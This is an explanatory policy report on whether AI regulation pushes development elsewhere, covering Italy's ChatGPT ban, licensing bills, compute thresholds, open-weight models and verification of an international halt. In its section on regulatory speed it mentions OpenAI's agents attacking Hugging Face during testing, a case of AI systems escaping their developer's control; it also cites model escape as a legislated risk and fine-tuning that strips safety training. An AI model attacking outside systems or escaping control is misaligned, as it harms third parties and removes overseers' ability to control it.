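*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the ban's effects by comparing more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, in Italy, Austria and France. Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and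 by about 21 points on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that first estimate of lost output in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain and measured output differently. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or task). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code or distracting them. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports an 8.7% fall in productivity immediately after the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also based on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout, so none of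 these figures measures the loss of all AI help.

The evidence on circumvention is more consistent. *Beyond Code* also found that searches for VPNs rose during the ban and fell back afterwards. A search doesn't prove that anyone reached ChatGPT, but the Tor figures suggest that some people did use tools to get around the ban.

Customers can use VPNs or Tor to get around a law tied to sales, even if no developer moves. A company that officially left Europe would therefore lose slightly less business, since it could keep some of its users. But many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so leaving could still mean losing business customers, which a developer would hardly want.

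### Evidence of "regulatory flight"

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They use the term "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop a technology in certain regions because the rules there are stricter. They mention it in only one sentence, citing one earlier work, and don't estimate how often it happens. Their definition also doesn't require development to move elsewhere, and an organisation that gives up a project in Europe may not start it anywhere else.

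Chappidi and Singh also examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Organisations had abandoned 85% of them after putting them into use. This makes the database a poor source of evidence on whether companies move abroad to avoid AI laws, since a company that quietly opened its laboratory in another country would cause no incident to record.

Surveys of company founders have a different problem, because founders can consider a move without ever making it. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain also had no general AI law for them to avoid by moving, and Tech Nation itself stressed shortages of capital and specialist staff when explaining the result.

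Investment figures are also inconclusive. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but his own figures fit this poorly. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9.3 billion, although China already had binding rules on generative AI and the United States had no comparable federal law. But the whole difference shouldn't be credited to light regulation either. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Those problems are older than the AI Act, so judging the law by a simple count of companies or investments in Europe after it passed would mean blaming it for their effects.

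### Whether regulation costs much speed

Abiri calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three premises he says it rests on: that a burst of speed can produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first improves security more than hasty deployment harms it.

Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead by pointing out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Rivals clearly match particular models quickly, but the leader can keep releasing better ones, and Chinese models still trail by about seven months on average. Abiri's point is more useful for judging the effect of regulation. If rivals can catch up by copying, a country that loses a few months to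 regulation can probably recover them.

His security objection depends on how dangerous haste is. After he wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack strengthens his case because it showed that a leading developer could lose control of its own systems while testing them.

Abiri's claim that good regulation barely slows development has weaker support, because much of the evidence comes from other industries. Environmental economists have long debated the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed rules make companies innovate enough to more than cover the cost of complying. To support it, Abiri cites a review of 58 studies and credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with the rise of Tesla. However, the mandate helped Tesla by creating demand for what it already wanted to sell. An AI safety law might similarly help companies that sell security or testing, but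 a frontier developer would be in the position of the older carmakers. Studies of environmental rules also look at productivity over years, whereas AI developers worry about delays of months.

Some of Abiri's other examples make the wrong comparison. In Britain, financial companies in a supervised trial scheme got authorisation 40% faster than usual, but this compares the scheme with ordinary regulation rather than with no regulation. America's drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows a regulator can become much faster, but a 9.9-month review of every new AI model would still be longer than the American lead over China. Abiri also presents, as early evidence about AI, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey concerned digital assets.

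China's rules of July 2023 require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, but that most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The first companies under a new law may therefore lose much more time than later ones. The rules cover public release, so even Baidu could keep improving its model while it waited.

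How much a required review slows a developer depends heavily on whether work stops during it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 13 weeks and the law adds a two-week review to each. If the developer trains its next model during the review, every release comes two weeks later, but the delay doesn't grow. If all work stops during the review, each model takes 15 weeks, and the developer loses about seven weeks a year. A rival that started seven months behind and kept finishing a model every 13 weeks would catch up in about 4.4 years.

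The design of AI rules matters a great deal, as it does in environmental and financial regulation. Fixed deadlines and clear requirements let companies plan, and a well-staffed regulator causes less delay. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive: the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. His evidence supports the view that AI regulation can be cheap, but it doesn't establish that the laws now in force are cheap.

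### Weaker rules without anyone moving

Governments may weaken their rules because they fear companies will leave, and the companies then have no need to move. Britain is a likely example. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI but hadn't yet done so. According to Abiri, policymakers who delayed the bill worried that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. Britain has more reason than the EU to worry, because it has a leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, but lacks what Ritchie and colleagues call the EU's "market-shaping power". Google could also move DeepMind's work to California without selling the company.

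The EU faced similar pressure while writing the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, as did Germany in Aleph Alpha. The final Act kept binding duties but relaxed some of them for open-weight models.

In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the main group of duties moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved back a year to August 2, 2028. Ekonomichna Pravda, a Ukrainian business newspaper, describes the package as a softening of the law.

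Competition with the United States probably contributed to the delay. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to deregulate, and in April 2025 the Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI and asked how to lighten the burden on smaller companies. But the Commission also had a practical reason for it, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The same package added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which a government that only wanted to attract developers would have had little reason to include.

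The delay also left frontier developers' duties in place, even though these companies can most credibly threaten to leave. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, on schedule. Asked about the proposed AI slowdown, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that complying with EU rules was a legal obligation, not a choice, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He added that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the leading models and was testing them. A better test will come if the Commission finds a violation and has to decide whether to fine an American company or block its model.

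The laws that pass despite companies' threats to move are a biased sample of the laws legislators consider. Suppose legislators consider ten AI laws, three of them strict enough to drive developers away, and drop those three because companies threaten to leave. A study of the remaining seven would find that no developers left. The lack of flight from California and Europe is therefore good evidence about transparency rules and safety plans in large markets, but weak evidence about what developers would do if a law stopped them from training their next model.

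## Licences, computing thresholds and open-weight models

European and American AI laws mostly let companies build a model without prior approval and hold them accountable afterwards. A licensing law would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. China's security assessment of chatbots comes closest, but it covers only public release. No country yet licenses frontier training, so any estimate of how much development a licence would displace is a forecast.

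### Who would apply and what a regulator could refuse

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. A company needs a permit to build a nuclear reactor and a licence to run it. Before starting development, an AI developer would similarly have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model would be safe enough to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight may train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its rules would cover models trained in the country and models trained anywhere by companies with headquarters there, so those companies couldn't escape the rules just by renting a data centre abroad.

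In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of the largest models would have to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model has to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in testing. Under the bill, the energy secretary would recommend licensing requirements within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as an institutional foundation for governing AI.

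Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal of October 2026 is closer to a true licence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before releasing them. The framework doesn't define "AI company", and Jayapal hasn't yet turned it into a bill.

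Other proposals would let companies release models unless the government intervened. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would allow emergency orders against a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would require the government to ask a federal judge for an order. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, with more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

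| Proposal | Who is covered | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Release by a developer that refuses testing |
| Jayapal's charter | All AI companies | Operating without a charter, or releasing a high-risk system without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Development, internal use or release that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
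| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research | Release or use, through a judge |

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a power to block unsafe models, and that companies could challenge such blocks in court. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto from Trump, who opposes a slowdown.

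If a government could control only the release of models, a laboratory could still train one and use it for research. Of the four proposals in the table, the FRONTIER Act most clearly covers training and research use, but only in an emergency.

### Why the rules count operations and revenue

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that gives developers more scrutiny when a measured quantity exceeds a fixed value. Regulators can't measure a model's danger directly before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how many operations the training run will take, because it has to reserve the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore defends training compute as an objective, if indirect, measure that lets regulators step in early.

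The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Gomes notes that the European Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order also set its reporting threshold at 10^26, but Trump revoked the order.

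A House draft of June 2026, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue indicates who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it sells anything. Anthropic's draft tries to catch such laboratories by also counting research spending, but a start-up that spent $900 million a year on research and had no sales would still be exempt.

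### Getting beneath a threshold

A training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Developers can already get more capability out of less training by fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody else has trained, reusing or expanding parts of existing models, or distilling a stronger model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

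Developers can also let the finished model compute for longer, since a training threshold doesn't count computation after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. But the developer or its customers must then pay for the extra computation every time they use the model.

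Better methods further reduce the computation needed for a given capability each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP will need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. The requirement will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP about a month after that.

Estimates of this improvement vary a good deal. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing power needed to match an early image-recognition model had halved every 16 months. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

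| Time to halve the computing power needed | Yearly improvement | Needed two years later, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Even the fastest of these rates wouldn't let small developers reach a new capability first, because the largest developers use the better methods too. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP while everyone else stays under 10^26. If efficiency triples each year, the others need about 25 months to match its model. They could shorten that wait by copying the model, but only once it exists.

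By the same calculation, a developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice a threshold of 10^26, could wait about seven and a half months for better methods and get the same result without a licence. That would be quicker than applying if the regulator took ten months over each application, roughly as America's drug regulator does. A developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would still do better to apply, because it would have to wait longer for methods that good. A slow regulator would therefore mostly push runs from just above the threshold to just below it, while the largest runs stayed under supervision.

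If the regulator instead refused to license the training run of 10^27 operations, and nobody else could do it, the capability would arrive about two years later in a model that needed no licence. The delay might help safety researchers a great deal. But unless the regulator lowered the threshold in the meantime, the first developer to build the dangerous system would be one it didn't supervise.

Regulators are therefore under pressure to move thresholds in both directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. A regulator worried that the same amount of training can now produce a more capable model would lower it. The European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a new act of Congress for each change. A low threshold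 would also require monitoring far more people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements and finds that licensing or monitoring would begin at thresholds from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. The strictest proposal would regulate clusters as small as 16 H100 chips.

Karnofsky raised a related worry in *We're Not Ready*. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave developers free to improve their algorithms, refine finished models and buy more chips. When the ban ended, or when somebody found a method it didn't cover, progress could be much faster than it would have been without a ban, with "a more intense international race". Even so, he tentatively supported an American limit on training runs.

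### Restricting open-weight models

People run open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer can watch for misuse or cut off a dangerous user. Gomes argues that restricting access to these models may still make people less safe, depending on which alternatives they have.

Gomes expects that if a government restricts access without offering a supervised substitute, users will turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips. He thinks a substitute such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised prices would keep more of them where somebody can audit their work, although those who want to avoid oversight would still leave. He would instead let the models circulate and build checks into the chips to prove compliance with the rules. He concedes that chips already in use would keep running for years without those checks.

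His evidence for the first outcome includes no case of a government restricting open-weight models. He points out that by 2025 the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that tools such as Ollama let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them. That suggests a restriction would be hard to enforce, but not that a restriction has driven people to run models this way. He also cites chip smuggling and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their employers had banned. One disobedient employee is enough to put an organisation in that 69%, so the survey doesn't show how much use the bans prevented. Many of those employees were probably using a service like ChatGPT, which its developer can monitor even if their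 employer can't.

The argument also fits open-weight models less well than closed ones. Someone who switches from an American open-weight model to a Chinese one is unsupervised either way, and if some users move to a monitored service instead, oversight improves. The case Gomes describes looks more like the American ban of June 2026 on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Those customers lost a service that Anthropic could monitor, their own governments offered no substitute, and Zhipu announced a cheap open-weight model the next day.

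Gomes also objects that a ban would miss the main weakness, which is how easily people can strip out a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues, whom he cites, did this with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20, on one of OpenAI's closed models as well as on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. That is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services too. But OpenAI can inspect a customer's training examples and close the account, and nobody has that control over a downloaded copy.

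### Why Chinese open-weight models gained users

Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models on Hugging Face over the previous year, and American developers for just under 16%. Figures for actual use are harder to find. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13% of its traffic over a year, up from about 1% in some weeks of late 2024. Neither figure represents the whole market, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and most large companies buy directly from developers instead of through OpenRouter.

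Open-weight models have also become better substitutes for closed ones. The British AI Security Institute estimated that in mid-2026 the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. This suggests that a ban on American open-weight releases could keep little from users abroad, who would get a similar model from China within months if they didn't have one already.

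But restrictions on releasing models can't have caused much of this shift, because the United States had hardly any. American companies chose to keep their best models closed, mainly because they sell access to them and publishing the weights would let every cloud provider compete to run them. Some companies also worry about misuse, but no law made OpenAI or Anthropic withhold their weights. The shift therefore can't be used to calculate a leakage rate, which requires work that a restriction stopped.

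Chip controls may have indirectly encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights. A developer that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers can still win them by releasing a model's weights and letting them supply the hardware. DeepSeek acknowledged a chip shortage when it released V4. But it was already publishing its weights before the shortage became so severe, and challengers often use free models to attract users from established competitors.

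The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would restrict open-weight releases because it counts publishing a model's weights as deployment. American developers could still publish if they joined the bill's testing programme. A Chinese developer with no property or customers in the United States could ignore its fine, so the bill might give Chinese open-weight models a further advantage.

### The complaint that a freeze would protect the leaders

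Smaller AI developers have objected that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and feared that a freeze would preserve that gap.

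The displacement claim is that restrictions help followers, but these companies predict that restrictions would hurt followers. The two predictions can't both be right about the same follower's progress under the same rule. Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps its old pace unless a rule stops it. The table shows the gap in months of progress at that pace.

| Rule | Gap after one year |
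|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 months |
| Everyone stops where they are | 6 months |
| Everyone slows to half speed | 6 months |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | None |
| Only the leader slows to half speed | None |
| Only the leader stops | The follower is 6 months ahead |

Bellamy's complaint applies to a freeze that stops everyone where they are. A slowdown that covers everyone would also delay the follower, which would need twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. But most of the proposed thresholds would work more like a ceiling, restricting a company trying to train the largest model yet while leaving followers free to catch up.

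Frosst's objection makes more sense as a claim about customers than about capability. A private agreement among the largest laboratories wouldn't bind Cohere, which would fall in one of the last two rows unless it depended on copying the leaders. But if everyone's models were about equally good, buyers might stay with their existing suppliers, and the companies with the most data centres could undercut the rest. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, feared that smaller companies would have to sell themselves to a large one or close. A slowdown could therefore let followers catch up in capability while the leaders kept the market.

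The cost of complying could also favour the leading companies. If a licence cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earned $100 million. A revenue trigger avoids this by exempting small companies, but unsupervised work can then grow in them. Under Jayapal's charter, even small companies would have to apply, which might drive some of them out of business but would leave fewer places at home for work to move to.

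The effect can also differ between followers. An American law that applied to every company selling models in the United States would burden Cohere as well as OpenAI, and a Chinese developer with no American customers would gain on both.

### The antitrust suit over a coordinated slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when the heads of the other companies publicly supported Amodei's essay. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories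 described intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

Public agreement with an essay is very different from a contract, and the companies have kept releasing models since. The court hasn't decided whether there was an illegal agreement. In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and take the dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

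The subscribers don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. But a company that does so loses ground to rivals that carry on, which is why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. If the subscribers win, slowing down alone would be the only voluntary restraint companies could legally use, and it is the kind most likely to shift development to rivals. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety, while Altman thought companies could begin without one, the Los Angeles Times reports. A licensing law would largely avoid the problem, because companies can obey the same rule without agreeing among themselves.

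## An international halt and clandestine projects

If every country halted AI development at the same time, developers who complied wouldn't fall behind one another, and only those who cheated could gain an advantage. Critics object that open societies would keep such an agreement while closed ones secretly broke it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1972, three years after President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme. The treaty came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. By then Moscow had set up Biopreparat, a drug-making organisation that secretly developed weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and caused at least 66 deaths, which the government blamed on tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious,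 but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

So a government can break a treaty on a huge scale and hide most of the evidence for well over a decade. This treaty had no inspections, so the case is weaker evidence about treaties that have them. Biological weapons are also unusually easy to hide, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips that only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a town.

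It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Sinha points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. He cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. An AI treaty that likewise covered only what can be detected from a distance could limit chips and data centres. Enforcing anything more would require people or instruments inside the buildings.

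### What the proposed agreements would ban

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades. Members could respond to violations with sanctions or, if those failed, by disrupting the project responsible.

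Scher and colleagues largely accept the displacement claim for partial agreements. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the strict draft treaty allows. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals for outright bans, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit makes violators easier to find because they need more chips to exceed it, but it also lets developers who comply get closer to whatever the treaty is meant to prevent.

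The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends restrictions short of a halt. Its scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies would keep training models below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people and use those systems to work on safety for roughly ten years.

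Amodei's September essay describes four levels of coordination with China, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the Cold War negotiations that capped American and Soviet missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself. Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on the inputs to AI research. He considers his embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, so a speed limit that covered China would probably require Chinese laboratories to admit evaluators too.

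Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Governments could still prepare for a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

### Ways to find hidden chips

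The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification broadly as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. *How to Catch a GPU* divides verification of a halt into three jobs: controlling the chips at monitored sites, bringing every new chip to such a site, and finding chips already hidden. It expects the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous.

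A register would record each AI chip's path from the factory to a data centre. This should work well for new chips because so few companies make advanced processors, memory and EUV machines. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the coalition could stop production there.

Chips already sold are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Governments could demand sales records that Epoch can't see, but smugglers falsify those records. Engineers may eventually build chips that report their own location and activity, but this technology is at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues note that an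 owner could refuse to update a chip's software.

Governments can already use satellites to look for secret data centres without the other side's permission. They can recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but few buildings that small have the cooling towers or large chillers it needs, while smaller clusters can be housed in buildings that look ordinary.

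| Cluster in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite would see | Data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is one public analysis with little data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Clymer wasn't looking for disguised buildings, and a government could hide its chips underground or beside a factory that already needs heavy cooling.

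Power monitoring can help find hidden data centres, which draw a steady load day and night that shows up in electricity records if the utility cooperates. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady loads, so a 10 MW load is only a reason to look more closely. A 100 kW load does not stand out among millions of commercial customers. A military could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

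Only inspectors and instruments on site can check what chips are doing. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. Cameras and human inspectors are already available. Alexander expects the more sophisticated monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cautions that nobody has established how well some of the hardware would work in practice.

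Inspectors also need to know where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests searching declared data centres for secret rooms and for chips in areas that supposedly contain none. It also suggests watching who buys data centre equipment, which might lead inspectors to an undeclared site.

**Intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and interviews might expose a project that satellites had missed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and usable within a year. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough to keep track of many of them. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because its physicists had stopped publishing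 on nuclear fission. A ban on AI research would remove that clue, because everybody would stop publishing.

An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), already included protection for whistleblowers. Governments could offer them rewards and asylum almost immediately. But a small project employs fewer people who might talk, and talking is more dangerous in some countries than in others. Whistleblowers would probably expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating, so the critics are right about open societies on this point.

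False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose 10,000 buildings have the power supply and cooling of a 1 MW data centre, and one of them secretly houses a forbidden cluster. A test that detects 90% of such clusters and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would flag about 100 buildings without a cluster and probably the one with it. Inspectors would then need permission to enter about 100 sites, some perhaps military, to find one violation.

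Using several detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance per year of exposing a project, they would expose it within one year about 66% of the time and within three years about 96% of the time. But a competent government would try to defeat all of them at once, so their failures wouldn't be fully independent.

### How large a secret project could be

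*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately hides them. With active concealment, it doesn't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, although it describes the larger size as difficult to hide. The million or so chips that researchers can't account for give a very rough upper limit on how many could be in hidden clusters.

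The AI Futures Project modelled a Chinese government that began diverting chips a year before an agreement. Even against competent American enforcement, the government could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this range. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody would later find the secret project.

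The two estimates are closer than they appear. The scenario is set at the end of the decade, and a median of 1.5 million chips implies a world stock of more than 100 million. The same percentages of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count give a range of 20,000 to 280,000, close to the one in *How to Catch a GPU*. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret projects, and they still consider their estimate very uncertain.

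How soon anyone would find such a project depends largely on what intelligence agencies can do by combining their methods, which outsiders can't judge well. The Soviet weapons programme suggests that detection could take many years. But Soviet scientists didn't have to get their equipment from an industry under foreign inspection, and the treaty gave other countries no right to inspect a suspicious building.

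### Why a longer halt is harder to enforce

Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100-class chips. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 15 MW. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and real training runs might achieve 40% of that, so the cluster would perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold, would take the cluster about four years. If training methods became nine times as efficient, it could get the same result in a little over five months.

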